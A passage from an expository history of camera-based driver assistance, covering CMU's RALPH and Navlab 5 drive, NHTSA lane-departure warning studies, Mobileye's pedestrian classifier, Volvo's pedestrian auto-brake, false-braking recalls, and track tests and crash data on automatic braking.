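RALPH therefore adapted to the road without a trained network. It took its template from camera images, and an engineer could read both the rule that turned the template into a steering command and the assumptions the program made. For example, the template for the road ahead is correct only if the curvature stays nearly constant between the foreground and the distance. By contrast, Pomerleau had discovered ALVINN's reliance on a grass verge only after its networks steered badly without one.

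### Pittsburgh to San Diego

To test RALPH on more kinds of road, Pomerleau and Jochem drove it across the United States in July 1995, on a trip they called No Hands Across America. Their vehicle, Navlab 5, was a 1990 Pontiac minivan that a manager at the parts maker Delco had saved from being scrapped. They fitted it with a camera, a gyroscope, a satellite receiver and a single computer about as powerful as a 486 PC. Building the system took about four months and cost less than $20,000. Companies donated equipment in return for stickers on the van, and T-shirt sales helped pay for food and hotels. The only approval Jochem mentioned was from the university's trustees, and he was not sure they had given it.

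An electric motor turned the steering wheel. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*, the researchers worked the throttle and brake, so they had to keep a safe distance from other vehicles themselves. This was Level 1 automation on SAE's later scale. The van set out on 23 July and reached San Diego on 31 July. By Jochem's figures, RALPH steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles (4,501 of 4,585 km), or 98.2%.

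The route was almost entirely motorway, but its surfaces varied. Some Californian motorways had reflectors instead of painted lines, and these were nearly invisible by day, so RALPH followed the oil stain down the middle of the lane. On wet roads where glare hid the markings, it followed the tracks left by the vehicle in front. On freshly paved roads without markings, it followed the edge of the paving, but only in daylight, and it failed at night on ten miles of such road in Kansas. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) also lists low sun and shadows among the conditions in which the researchers had to take the wheel. RALPH had the most trouble in city traffic, which hid the markings.

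In Europe, VaMP, the Mercedes from Ernst Dickmanns's group, drove to Denmark that November, controlling its speed as well as its steering. Its hand-written software searched black-and-white images for edges, a narrower kind of evidence than the stains and ruts that RALPH could use. The group's account, *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, reports more than 1,600 km of automated driving between Munich and Odense. The safety driver started each of the more than 400 lane changes because the car had no view to the rear, and at top speed also had to watch for distant obstacles. *H.2.4 Sedan car VaMP 1993* describes the safety driver as "always in charge", with a second person in the back to operate the computers.

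VaMP automated more of the driving than Navlab 5, but Navlab 5 drove much farther. Dickmanns's group reported that VaMP drove more than 100 km without interruption five times, and that the longest stretch was about 160 km. The group's main conclusion was that the next system should check for its own errors at every level, from detecting edges to deciding what to do.

### What 98.2% measures

Carnegie Mellon presented 98.2% as the share of the distance over which the van steered itself, but the team's report to NHTSA defined it as RALPH's "availability", the share of the trip during which the program tracked the road correctly. (The mileage in that report, 2,796 out of 2,850, gives 98.1%.) The team assumed that the human driver steered correctly, and counted RALPH as wrong if following its suggestion would have changed the van's sideways acceleration by 0.04 g or more compared with the driver's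 steering.

While RALPH's motor was turning the wheel, there was no human steering to compare it with. A disagreement could presumably appear only once somebody took the wheel, so the two definitions would be nearly the same in practice. Both would then depend on when the people in the van chose to step in.

The 0.04 g limit was also fairly loose. A constant sideways acceleration of that size moves a vehicle 0.8 metres in two seconds and 1.8 metres in three. A minivan centred in a motorway lane has roughly 0.9 metres to spare on each side. An error just inside the limit would carry the minivan to the lane line in a little over two seconds if the error persisted and nobody corrected it.

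The 98.2% figure does not show how many takeovers there were. RALPH did not steer for 52 miles of the trip, ten of them on the road in Kansas. The other 42 miles could have been 42 takeovers of a mile each, or about one every 65 miles, or 420 takeovers of a tenth of a mile each, or about one every seven miles. NVIDIA's later percentage for DAVE-2, by contrast, was based on a count of interventions.

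The percentage also doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had taken over. An error that might have taken the van onto the shoulder and back on an empty road might have killed someone if a lorry had been alongside. Companies' later counts of disengagements, such as Google's, show how often people took over, but not what would have happened otherwise. The percentage also depends on the route, since a few hundred extra miles of well-marked motorway would have raised it without any change to the program.

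Even so, the share of a trip driven under automation remained in use as a measure. In 2015 the parts supplier Delphi sent an Audi 3,400 miles across the country, and *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* (Durbin, 2015) reported that the car steered itself 99% of the time. That figure is slightly higher than the one from 1995, but the difference is weak evidence of how much the technology had improved, because the Audi carried radar as well as cameras and the two cars took different routes. The project ADS for Rural America (2024) makes better use of the measure by driving the whole of one fixed route in each of its six phases and comparing the share under automation. This removes one source of error, though the number and seriousness of the takeovers still need to be recorded separately.

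Jochem said in an interview with Lindahl (*Where Autonomous Vehicles Will Go Next*, 2026) that driverless taxis are about as good as human drivers in the cities where they operate, and that the last 0.00001% of unusual cases are often the hardest to learn. Cases that rare would not show up in a figure given to one decimal place.

### Testing the cameras for NHTSA

The NHTSA programme dealt with crashes in which a single vehicle leaves the road. In 1992 the United States had about 1.2 million of these crashes, which killed 14,031 people and accounted for more than 40% of deaths inside vehicles. To find existing forward-facing camera systems, the project team contacted companies and laboratories on three continents. Most had abandoned their systems, kept them secret or considered them unready. The team ended up testing ALVINN and RALPH, so Carnegie Mellon, the main contractor, was evaluating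 its own inventions.

The ALVINN team measured how fog affected the system's steering. They trained networks on clear pictures of three kinds of road, then tested them on other pictures of the same roads, degraded using software written to predict how well military sensors would see a target. The steering barely worsened until visibility fell below about 300 metres, then deteriorated quickly. The test did not include snow or reflections from wet roads.

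To test RALPH, a person watched videos of real drives and used a mouse to mark the lane about 25 metres ahead. The program's estimate differed from the person's by 13.2 cm on average. The average difference ranged from 11.1 cm on a motorway at night to 15.8 cm on a rural road facing the rising sun. Some of the difference was human error, since one person's two markings of the same video differed by 7.3 cm.

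On this evidence, low sun made RALPH only about two centimetres less accurate. Yet low sun was one of the conditions in which the researchers had to take the wheel on the way to San Diego. Each video covered only four to nine miles, and an average over such a short drive can easily miss the places where tracking fails altogether. Longer driving exposed more of these failures. By 1997 the programme had covered over 15,000 road miles with RALPH. The typical position error was still small, about 12 cm at a distance of 60 metres, but RALPH failed in low sun and in glare from wet roads.

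### Warning a distracted driver

To turn a position estimate into a warning, the simplest method was to calculate the time to line crossing:

TLC = D ÷ V,

where D is the distance from the nearest tyre to the lane boundary and V is the speed at which the car is drifting towards it. A tyre 0.6 metres from the line and drifting at half a metre per second will cross it in 1.2 seconds. If the result falls below a threshold, the system warns the driver.

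A second method compared the driver's steering with the steering the system recommended and gave a warning when the two paths would soon diverge. This was closely related to the test used on the cross-country drive, except that the warning system treated a disagreement as the driver's mistake rather than RALPH's.

Tijerina, Jackson and colleagues (1995), in the second volume of *Run-Off-Road Collision Avoidance Countermeasures Using IVHS Countermeasures*, tested such warnings on 64 people in a moving simulator at the University of Iowa. Sixteen drove without warnings, and the other 48 received them by sound, touch or both. At one point, while the driver was busy with a task inside the car, a simulated gust of wind pushed the car sideways. The gust was small for half the drivers and large for the other half.

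Five of the 16 unassisted drivers crashed, or 31%, compared with four of the 48 assisted drivers, or 8%. Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce such a difference. Suppose the warnings had no effect and the same nine people would have crashed in any case. The probability that exactly k of them were among the 16 unassisted drivers is

P(k) = C(16, k) × C(48, 9 − k) ÷ C(64, 9),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Adding the probabilities for five or more gives 0.036. Chance alone would therefore produce a result at least this favourable to the warnings about once in 28 trials.

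That probability is just below the customary limit of 0.05. With one fewer crash among the unassisted drivers, it would have been 0.10. The size of the benefit is even less certain. The warnings cut the crash rate by 73% in this sample, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 13% to 92%.

Tijerina and colleagues also compared how far the car drifted, how quickly the driver steered and how well the driver recovered. Because they made up to 39 comparisons for each measurement, they called a difference real only if its p-value was below 0.0025. No difference between assisted and unassisted drivers after the gust met that standard, and the crash result would not have met it either. A more lenient limit is arguably appropriate for a single comparison of all assisted with all unassisted drivers. Even so, the trial supports only a provisional view that warnings prevent crashes.

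The trial is even weaker evidence about any particular warning, because the 48 assisted drivers were spread over 24 combinations of signal, timing and method of calculation, an average of two per combination. The trial also studied how people reacted to warnings, so it could not show how often a camera would fail to give one.

The evidence from ordinary driving was firmer. In a three-minute stretch early in the session, drivers with sound warnings strayed over the left-hand line 3.5 times on average, compared with 10.7 times for unassisted drivers, a difference that did meet the strict standard. But the warnings were frequent, going off 13.5 times in the three minutes when set to sound early and 7.8 times when set to sound later. Drivers with the earlier setting crossed the left-hand line 2.4 times, compared with 5.7 for those with the later one, so designers had to weigh fewer crossings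 against more warnings, a trade-off similar to that in setting a pedestrian detector's threshold. The drivers were lukewarm about the systems.

### Draft specifications

The programme turned its results into 60 draft specifications for warning systems. One of them required a system to recognise when its performance had degraded, stop operating and tell the driver. Pomerleau had worked on recognising degraded performance with ALVINN's reliability estimate, and Dickmanns's group had reached a similar conclusion after the drive to Denmark. On the way to San Diego, RALPH could usually detect when it had lost the road, and it told the driver. The team's report gives no count of the times it failed to detect this. Those cases matter most in a warning system, because a driver who hears nothing can't tell whether the car is safely in its lane or the system has lost the road.

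The work led to *Run-Off-Road Collision Avoidance Using IVHS Countermeasures Task 6 Supplemental Report*, which gives performance guidelines and test procedures for manufacturers of lane-drift and curve-speed warnings. Pomerleau and Jochem's company, AssistWare Technology, sold a version of RALPH that warned drivers of commercial vehicles when they left their lane. The company later developed the lane-drift warning for a government field test in which 78 people drove a total of 130,000 km.

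## Camera classifiers in production cars: Mobileye and Volvo, 2004–2015

RALPH followed lanes using a written rule, but nobody had a rule for recognising people, so detecting pedestrians with a camera required a trained classifier. Many carmakers got theirs from Mobileye, which Amnon Shashua, a computer science professor, and Ziv Aviram founded in Israel in 1999. According to Mobileye's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2014), a draft prospectus for its share sale, the company began work on detecting vehicles with a single camera in 2000 and on detecting pedestrians in 2002.

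### The 2004 detector

*Pedestrian Detection for Driving Assistance Systems* (Shashua, Gdalyahu and Hayun, 2004) described a prototype for use in daylight. It processed ten frames a second on a 1 GHz processor, and Mobileye was already moving the software to its own chip, the EyeQ.

The program first discarded rectangles that had too little texture to contain a person or were the wrong size for a person standing at that point in the scene. This left about 75 candidates per frame out of many thousands. The program then rescaled each one to 12 by 36 pixels.

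It then divided the candidate into nine overlapping parts. For each part it measured how strongly the brightness changed and in which direction, and summarised the result in 32 numbers that stayed much the same if an arm or leg moved slightly. A weighted sum turned the 32 numbers into a score. Training chose the weights w that minimised

α‖w‖² + Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²,

where xᵢ stands for the 32 numbers from training picture i, yᵢ is +1 for a pedestrian and −1 for anything else, and α is a constant that keeps the weights small.

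A single weighted sum works poorly because human shapes vary so much. The engineers therefore hand-sorted the training pictures into nine groups by pose, limb position and lighting, and trained separate weights for each. The nine parts and four pairs of parts gave 13 scores per group, or 117 in all. A training method called AdaBoost combined these scores into one decision. It works in rounds, each giving more weight to the examples misclassified in earlier rounds, and ends with a weighted vote.

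The training set contained 54,282 image patches, about half of them showing pedestrians. The training and test patches came from 50 hours of driving in Japan, Munich, Detroit and Israel. On 15,244 test patches, the classifier found 90% of pedestrians and mistook 5.5% of the other patches for pedestrians. Shashua and colleagues preferred a lower threshold, which raised these rates to 93.5% and 8%.

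Earlier researchers had reported one false positive per 10,000 or 15,000 patches. Shashua and colleagues explained that those tests took patches from all over the image, many of them very easy to reject, while their own used only patches that had passed the first stage. When they retrained two of the earlier designs on Mobileye's pictures, both did worse than the new one. *Pedestrian Detection*, the paper that introduced the Caltech videos, also found that error rates per patch can fail to predict how a detector performs on whole images.

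Candidates that passed the classifier went through an approval process lasting several frames. A second trained classifier, a decision tree, used the rhythm of the legs, any movement towards the car's path, the steadiness of the tracking and the consistency of the single-frame decisions. It also used scores from classifiers for vehicles, poles and guardrails. The system approved a candidate immediately if it moved strongly towards the car's path.

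Shashua and colleagues tested the complete system during five hours of driving in bright sunshine and dense traffic, mostly in Tokyo and Jerusalem. The figures for stationary pedestrians come from one of those hours, in a busy part of Tokyo. The researchers counted people walking along the road as stationary.

| Pedestrian | Detection rate wanted | Detection rate achieved | False positives allowed | False positives counted |
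|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving towards the car's path | over 95% | 96% | 1 in 3 hours | 1 in 5 hours |
| Stationary, in the path | over 95% | 93% | 1 in 3 hours | 3 in 1 hour |
| Stationary, outside the path | 95% | 85% | 360 per hour | 102 in 1 hour |

The limit for people outside the path was generous because the car would not act on them, only start tracking them in case they stepped into the path. Shashua and colleagues considered the result for people moving towards the path satisfactory in daylight and normal weather, but the tests covered little driving. A system that averaged nearly one false positive an hour would have about a 5% chance of producing at most one in five hours of driving. In one of the false positives, the system mistook a horse's legs for a person.

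### From false patches to false braking

Shashua and colleagues calculated that a classifier judging single frames would raise far too many false alarms. At 75 candidates per frame and ten frames a second, it makes 2.7 million decisions an hour. To keep false alarms to one every three hours, it could be wrong only once in 8.1 million decisions, a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. (The paper gives 10⁻⁸, which does not follow from its figures.) The actual rate of 8% was more than 600,000 times too high, and they did not expect a better single-frame classifier to close the gap.

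One false alarm every three hours might be tolerable from a warning light, but not from a system that brakes the car. Suppose a carmaker accepts one false braking in 50,000 km, which is more than three years of driving for someone who covers 15,000 km a year. At an average of 50 km/h, that distance takes 1,000 hours. The camera records 36,000 frames an hour, and each frame contains an average of six false positives (8% of 75). That makes 216 million false positives over 1,000 hours, of which at most one may trigger the brakes.

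The simplest remedy is to require several detections in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of k false positives in a row for the same candidate would be

P = 0.08ᵏ.

Multiplying P by the 2.7 billion decisions made in 1,000 hours gives the expected number of false confirmations, which falls to 0.36 when nine consecutive detections are required. But a real pedestrian must also be detected nine times in a row, and with a 93.5% chance each time, only 55% would be confirmed at the first attempt. The others would be confirmed only after the car had come closer. Accepting eight detections out of nine would raise the share confirmed at the first attempt to 89%, but would increase the expected number of false confirmations to 38.

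The calculation fails if errors persist, and there is good reason to think they do. A tenth of a second later, a post that resembled a person is still the same post, in the same light and only slightly larger in the image. Suppose, then, that after one false positive the chance of another in the next frame is 50% instead of 8%. The formula becomes

P = 0.08 × 0.5ᵏ⁻¹.

The table compares the two assumptions. Its last two columns give the expected number of false runs of the required length in 50,000 km.

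| Frames required in a row | Time at 10 frames a second | Pedestrians confirmed at first attempt | False runs, independent errors | False runs, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 93.5% | 216 million | 216 million |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 71% | 8,800 | 13.5 million |
| 9 | 0.9 s | 55% | 0.36 | 840,000 |
| 29 | 2.9 s | 14% | practically none | 0.8 |

If errors persist, the rule needs 29 frames, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 40 metres. The 50% figure is hypothetical, but even this moderate persistence makes the nine-frame rule wrong by a factor of more than two million.

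Misses also persist from frame to frame, as with the dark coat against a dark wall, so the column for real pedestrians is unrealistic too. A clearly visible pedestrian will probably pass the classifier in every frame, which makes the true confirmation rate higher than 55%.

The 2004 prototype combined repeated detections with other evidence. It approved people moving towards the car's path after an average of 4.6 frames at up to 15 metres, 11.2 frames at 15 to 25 metres and 21.7 frames at 25 to 30 metres. Much of the reduction in false positives came from using different kinds of evidence. A post may look like a person in every frame, but it has no walking rhythm, and a classifier trained on poles may recognise it. At the test-set error rate, the single-frame classifier would have produced some 216,000 false positives in the hour in Tokyo, while the full system reported 105 false pedestrians,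 three of them in the car's path. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the approval stage, because one object can cause false positives in many frames. Three false pedestrians an hour in the car's path is still 3,000 times the limit for a braking system allowed one error in 1,000 hours.

### Volvo's pedestrian brake

Mobileye's first chip went into production cars from BMW, General Motors and Volvo in 2007. It could warn of lane departure and, together with radar, support automatic braking for other vehicles. The EyeQ2, about six times faster, followed in 2010 and added pedestrian detection, first in the Volvo S60. According to a company announcement carried by Science 2.0, Mobileye provided the chip and the vision algorithms, and the supplier Delphi built them into a combined radar and camera system.

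Volvo Cars' *Pedestrian Detection with full auto brake* (2010) presented the function as a world first. A radar in the grille detected objects and measured their distance, and a camera behind the windscreen identified them. The car braked automatically only if both sensors confirmed the object. Volvo's earlier systems had braked for vehicles with up to half the car's braking power, and Volvo said improved sensors made full braking possible.

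Requiring radar to confirm a camera detection removes many errors that checking repeated camera images cannot. The camera may classify a shadow as a person for as long as it is in view, but the shadow returns no radar echo. If the camera reported three false pedestrians an hour in the car's path, as the 2004 prototype did in Tokyo, radar would have to reject all but one in 3,000 of them to meet the target of one false braking in 1,000 hours. That is plausible for shadows and reflections, but less so for posts and litter bins, which also return radar echoes.

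Requiring both sensors to detect a pedestrian also means that the system misses anyone either sensor misses. If the camera detected 93% of pedestrians and the radar 90% (an invented figure), and their misses were unrelated, the system would detect only 84%. Radar does have more difficulty detecting people than cars. Mobileye wrote in 2014 that radar was less sensitive to non-metal objects and had improved to the point of "possibly detecting pedestrians under certain scenarios".

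Volvo also limited false braking by making the system brake late. The owner's manual, Volvo Cars' *Collision warning system*, says the function activates "as late as possible in order to avoid unnecessary intervention". A person walking towards the kerb three seconds' drive ahead will usually stop, and a post straight ahead on a bend leaves the car's path when the driver steers. By the last second before a possible collision, most of these harmless situations have passed, and the camera has captured more frames, in which the object appears larger.

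The speed the car can lose in that last second can be calculated from the braking figures in *Benefit Estimation Model for Pedestrian Auto Brake Functionality*, a simulation study by the Volvo and Ford engineers Lindman, Ödblom and colleagues. The simulation assumes that the brakes respond after 0.1 seconds and that the deceleration then grows by 20 m/s² every second. If the deceleration reaches the system's maximum of 10 m/s², a car at 35 km/h stops in about eight metres, so it must start braking at least 0.83 seconds before it would otherwise hit the pedestrian. A car at 50 km/h that starts braking equally late still hits the pedestrian at about 28 km/h.

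These results are close to Volvo's claims. The company promised that the system would avoid collisions at up to 35 km/h and reduce the car's speed by up to 25 km/h when it was going faster. *Collision Warning with Full Auto Brake and Pedestrian Detection* (Coelingh, Eidehall and Bengtsson, 2010) gave the same limit for avoiding a collision but a larger speed reduction, 35 km/h, based on a limited set of scenarios. The system did not brake for pedestrians above 80 km/h.

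The system could not detect some pedestrians at any speed. Volvo Cars told owners that a pedestrian had to be visible at full length and at least 80 cm tall, and that the system could not detect anyone carrying a large object. Lindman and colleagues add that it was less likely to detect someone sitting down or partly hidden. The car switched pedestrian detection off in tunnels and in darkness, even where street lights were on. The restriction in darkness mattered because only 57% of the collisions between pedestrians and the fronts of cars in the German crash records that Lindman and colleagues used had happened in daylight.

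### Braking without radar, and the arrival of deep networks

A single camera could do without radar if it could judge distance and closing speed by itself. General Motors (2011) announced what it called the industry's first camera-based forward collision alert, which it had developed with Mobileye. Raphael, Kiefer and colleagues (2011), in *Development of a Camera-Based Forward Collision Alert System*, explained that it estimated the time to collision from the growth of the other vehicle in the image. If the image of a car grows by a factor of S between two frames that are Δt seconds apart, and the closing speed is constant, then

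time to collision = Δt ÷ (S − 1).

A car whose image grows from 50 to 52 pixels wide in a tenth of a second is 2.5 seconds away. The calculation requires neither the car's real width nor its distance. But measuring the second width as 51 pixels instead of 52 doubles the estimate to five seconds, so a system has to measure fractions of a pixel or compare frames that are further apart, which takes time.

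The alert only warned the driver. Camera-only pedestrian detection and automatic braking followed in 2013 on BMW and Nissan models, though the braking at first used only partial force. In its 2014 filing, Mobileye expected the first camera-only systems with full braking in early 2015, on the EyeQ3 chip. By March 2014, about 3.3 million vehicles contained Mobileye products, though many of these only gave warnings.

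Mobileye's 2004 classifier predated deep networks in production cars, which probably arrived around 2015 with the EyeQ3 generation that Tesla also used for Autopilot. The date of the change is uncertain because suppliers advertised functions and chips but rarely disclosed the type of classifier. Buyers could not tell from the brochure or manual whether a deep network identified pedestrians.

### Validation by recorded drives and test fleets

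To measure how often a system brakes when it shouldn't, engineers need a great deal of uneventful driving. If they record the video and radar signals, they can replay them through each new version of the software, list every moment at which it would have braked, and check the recordings to see whether braking was warranted. Without any more driving, they can then find out whether a change that fixes one false braking causes others.

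A replay can show that the software would have braked, but not what would have happened next, because the car in the recording still moves as it did on the day. Engineers need a test track or a simulation to find that out.

Mobileye had more than 30,000 hours of recorded driving when it developed its automatic braking, which would be 1.5 million km at 50 km/h. By 2014 its collection covered millions of miles in more than 40 countries. Even if the final software had produced no false braking in the 30,000 hours, Mobileye could have concluded with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about one in 10,000 hours. At that rate, a million cars each driven for 300 hours a year would brake falsely 30,000 times a year.

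The recordings were also a less independent test than new recordings would have been, because Mobileye used its datasets both to "train and optimize" its algorithms and to validate them. The filing does not make clear how far the company kept the two uses apart.

Mobileye also said its collision warning was 99.99% accurate, but didn't say what this was a percentage of. If it meant that one frame in 10,000 was wrong, a camera running at ten frames a second would make 3.6 errors an hour. If it meant that one warning in 10,000 was false, most drivers would never get a false warning.

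Volvo relied on fleets of test cars as well as its supplier's recordings. In 2009 it drove a disguised S60 through Copenhagen, and Volvo Cars (2009) said the company had been working on pedestrian detection for ten years. Thomas Broberg, a safety adviser at the company, said in 2010 that test drives had helped to "train" the system to recognise how pedestrians looked and moved in different countries. This was a sensible precaution, because detectors trained on one set of pictures can perform badly on another. Lindman and colleagues reported that tests on public roads in several countries, with different types of drivers, had confirmed "with sufficient confidence" that the risk of false braking was acceptably low. They gave no rate or mileage, so outsiders could not check what risk Volvo had accepted.

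Volvo used simulation to assess the benefits of automatic braking. Lindman and colleagues reconstructed pedestrian crashes that happened in Germany from 1999 to 2007 on a computer, then replaced each car with a Volvo and reran the crash with the automatic brake switched on, keeping the driver's recorded behaviour the same. They estimated that if every car had the system, it would prevent about 24% of deaths among pedestrians struck by the front of a car.

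The simulation ran the real braking software, including its decision rules, so it was more informative than a simple assumption about braking distances. Its camera and radar, however, were geometrically ideal. The simulated camera needed the whole pedestrian in view for five consecutive frames, but it made no recognition errors, such as mistaking a person in a long coat for a post. The estimate therefore reflects the value of braking at the right moment more than how often the classifier would recognise a pedestrian. Crash tests and insurance data later provided better evidence.

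### False braking in customers' hands

Two American recalls from 2015 show what happened when false braking got past validation. In both cases the fault lay in the radar system.

Honda received the first complaint in November 2013, from Japan, where a car had braked with nothing in front of it and another vehicle had hit it from behind. Engineers examined the returned parts, found nothing wrong and made 94 test drives without reproducing the fault, according to Honda's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-301* (2015). A second complaint arrived in June 2014. The engineers reproduced the braking in October and identified the cause in November. When the car drove beside an iron fence while the vehicle ahead accelerated away, the program combined radar signals incorrectly and detected an obstacle that did not exist.

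The case calls into question the assumption that errors are independent. The fault occurred only in a particular scene, which had not appeared in 94 drives, rather than at random with a small probability per kilometre. A driver whose daily route included such a fence could have met it repeatedly. Confirming a detection over more frames offers little protection against an error that lasts as long as the scene does.

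Acura, Honda's luxury brand, recalled about 19,500 cars in the United States to update their software (Acura, 2015). It knew of one crash, the one in Japan. The recall in Japan covered 10,760 Accords, according to the transport ministry's notice *Vehicle Safety/Pollution Recall Campaign in Japan* (MLIT, 2015). In November 2015 the ministry published a further recall because some cars might have received obsolete replacement parts that still contained the old fault.

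Ford recalled the 2015 F-150 pickup because of a fault in its adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. When the pickup overtook a large, highly reflective lorry, the radar could place the lorry in the pickup's lane, and the pickup might brake until the error cleared. The recall affected nearly 37,000 vehicles in North America, and one accident might have been related to the fault (IndustryWeek, *Ford Recalls F-150 Pickups to Fix Cruise Control Braking*, 2015). The remedy was new radar software (NHTSA, 2015).

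Mobileye told investors that false braking by radar-only systems had led to recalls. Mobileye sold cameras, so it had an interest in saying this, but the Honda case supports the claim. The two recalls are much weaker evidence that trained cameras made fewer mistakes. Until 2015 few cars let a camera alone apply the brakes, and none of Mobileye's camera-only systems braked with full force, so a camera's false positive usually caused a needless warning or was stopped by the radar check. Carmakers also recall cars for false braking only when they or the regulator judge the fault a safety defect.

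Both manufacturers could trace the fault to a situation and correct the program. The correction took longer to reach the vehicles because owners had to visit a dealer. A year after Ford began notifying owners, its *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-614* (2016) showed that dealers had updated 25,536 of the 33,481 trucks in the American recall, or 76%.

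## Automatic braking on the test track and in traffic

Carmakers learned how well their automatic brakes worked from recorded drives and test fleets, but they kept most of that evidence private. Outsiders relied on track tests, which measured what a system did in a few chosen situations, and later on crash reports and insurance claims, which showed whether cars with the system crashed less often. These two sources agree fairly well on slow rear-end collisions. They differ most on pedestrians, because the early tests took place in daylight and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

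### Balloon cars and a mannequin on a cable

A track test of automatic braking needs a target that radar and cameras detect as they would a real obstacle, and that a car can hit repeatedly without damage. Carpenter, Feldmann and colleagues (2011) reported on a three-year American project to develop such tests in *Objective Tests for Automatic Crash Imminent Braking (CIB) Systems*. NHTSA sponsored the project, and companies that sold the systems carried it out, namely Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz and the suppliers Continental and Delphi.

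The target for rear-end tests was an inflatable "balloon car", which a motor could tow along the track on cables. In the simplest test, a driver approached the stationary balloon in a straight lane at a steady 20, 30 or 40 mph (32, 48 or 64 km/h), at least ten times at each speed. The engineers recorded how often the brakes came on and how much speed the car lost before impact. In a second test, the balloon moved more slowly than the car. In a third, both travelled at 20 mph, 17.8 metres apart, until the balloon began to slow at 0.3 g.

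Of three prototype cars tested with the stationary balloon, one braked in every run. Another braked in about three-quarters of its runs and lost roughly 18 km/h each time. The third, when it relied on a single camera, braked in only about half of its runs and lost very little speed, because it didn't brake until 0.6 seconds before impact and its brakes responded slowly.

Carpenter and colleagues called a test validated if repeated runs gave similar results, the test distinguished better systems from worse ones, and the systems braked often enough to be measured. All three rear-end tests met these criteria, but the team had not checked whether cars that did well on the track also had fewer crashes.

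None of the tests with crossing traffic qualified. When the balloon crossed the car's path at a right angle, the one prototype tested in the final phase braked in four of 31 runs and hardly slowed. When the balloon turned left across the car's path, no prototype braked in any of 32 development runs. The consortium ruled both tests, and those for head-on collisions and poles, outside the project's scope because systems likely to reach the market soon could not handle them. In the fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car hit a lorry turning across the road.

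Pedestrian tests fell into a middle category, "further development required". The team had no acceptable mannequin until the last phase, when it chose an inflatable one whose radar echo resembled that of an average adult. It checked the mannequin's appearance with the pedestrian classifiers in the prototypes' own cameras. This ensured that the cameras could recognise the mannequin, but a target chosen this way may be easier to recognise than many real pedestrians.

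A mannequin, hung from cranes, crossed at 3 mph in front of a car travelling at 20 mph, and no prototype braked for it. An experimental stereo camera, which did not brake the car but recorded when it would have, tracked the mannequin in all four of its runs. It would have braked one second before impact in two runs and by 0.6 seconds before impact in all four.

Geometry may explain the delay. A person walking at 3 mph covers 1.34 metres per second. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and the middle of its bumper hits them, they entered its path only 0.67 seconds before impact. To brake earlier, a system has to predict that someone still outside the car's path will keep walking.

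The consortium also collected six weeks of data on public roads to find out what caused false braking. Radar reacted to overhead structures and to roadside objects at the start and end of bends. Shadows and reflections on the road disturbed the camera. Engineers can reproduce such a trigger on a track once they know of it, but they could not have known to test Honda's system beside an iron fence until a customer's car had braked next to one.

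### Ratings for car buyers

Euro NCAP, the European consumer-testing organisation, began scoring automatic braking in 2014, with separate tests for low-speed "City" systems and higher-speed "Inter-Urban" ones. In 2016 it added tests, run only in daylight, in which adult and child dummies moved into the car's path.

In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, had introduced ratings for automatic braking in 2013. In its tests, cars drove toward a stationary target at 12 and 25 mph (19 and 40 km/h). According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system could earn an "advanced" rating by slowing the car by 10 mph in one of the tests or by 5 mph in both. A system could therefore earn that rating by slowing a car from 25 to 15 mph, even if the car then hit the target.

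NHTSA tried out its test procedures on production cars. For *NHTSA’s 2013 Light Vehicle CIB/DBS Performance Evaluation*, Forkenbrock put seven vehicles through seven manoeuvres with two kinds of target, partly to see how much the choice of target affected the results. Forkenbrock and Snyder tested four more vehicles in 2014. In November 2015 NHTSA added automatic braking for rear-end collisions to the technologies it recommended to car buyers.

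Low test speeds flatter a system that brakes late. If a car travelling at speed v starts to brake at a time T before it would hit a stationary object, it has a distance of vT in which to slow down. With a constant deceleration a, it hits the object at

impact speed = √(v² − 2avT),

or stops in time if the expression under the root is zero or less. One of the consortium's prototypes braked at 0.6 g from one second before impact. If its brakes had reached full force immediately, the results would have been as follows.

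| Speed when braking begins | Impact speed | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | stops in time | 32 km/h |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 17 km/h | 31 km/h |
| 40 mph (64 km/h) | 38 km/h | 27 km/h |
| 50 mph (80 km/h) | 55 km/h | 25 km/h |

This ideal car also stops in time from 25 mph, so it would have earned full marks for braking in both of the original IIHS tests. From 50 mph, it hits the obstacle at 55 km/h (34 mph), even though the classifier may work equally well at both speeds.

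### Rear-end crashes in six countries

To find out whether automatic braking reduced crashes, researchers had to allow for exposure, meaning how much each group of cars was driven and in what traffic. A model with few crashes may have covered few kilometres. In *Effectiveness of low speed autonomous emergency braking in real-world rear-end crashes*, Fildes, Keall and colleagues (2015) used induced exposure, a method that needs no mileage records. They assumed that when a car is hit from behind, the other driver is usually at fault, so the number of times this happens to a group of cars indicates how much those cars are on the road. They compared that number with the number of times the same cars hit another vehicle from behind.

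Researchers in five European countries and Australia applied this method to police records of injury crashes between two cars from 2009 onwards. In one country, cars with automatic braking had run into the car in front 21 times and been hit from behind 84 times. For similar cars without it, the figures were 202 and 435. The odds ratio is

(21 ÷ 84) ÷ (202 ÷ 435) = 0.54,

which corresponds to 46% fewer rear-end crashes. The team combined the six ratios on a logarithmic scale and gave each country a weight of

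w = 1 ÷ (1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d),

where a to d are its four crash counts, so small counts had little influence. The combined ratio was 0.62, a reduction of 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 53%.

The interval is wide because cars with automatic braking had caused only 88 of the crashes. Data from two countries carried about two-thirds of the total weight. Most of the equipped cars were Volvo XC60s, whose low-speed system worked only up to 30 km/h, or 50 km/h in later versions. Such systems typically used a laser sensor with a range of six to eight metres. The study therefore provides good evidence for automatic braking but little about trained cameras.

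Insurance claims also showed a reduction in crashes. Fildes and colleagues cite a 2011 analysis by the Highway Loss Data Institute, the sister organisation of the IIHS, that put it at 22–27%. Claims include small bumps that the police never hear about, so the two figures measure somewhat different things. They are still broadly similar, which makes it less likely that either result is due to how the crashes were recorded.

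### Other explanations for the reduction

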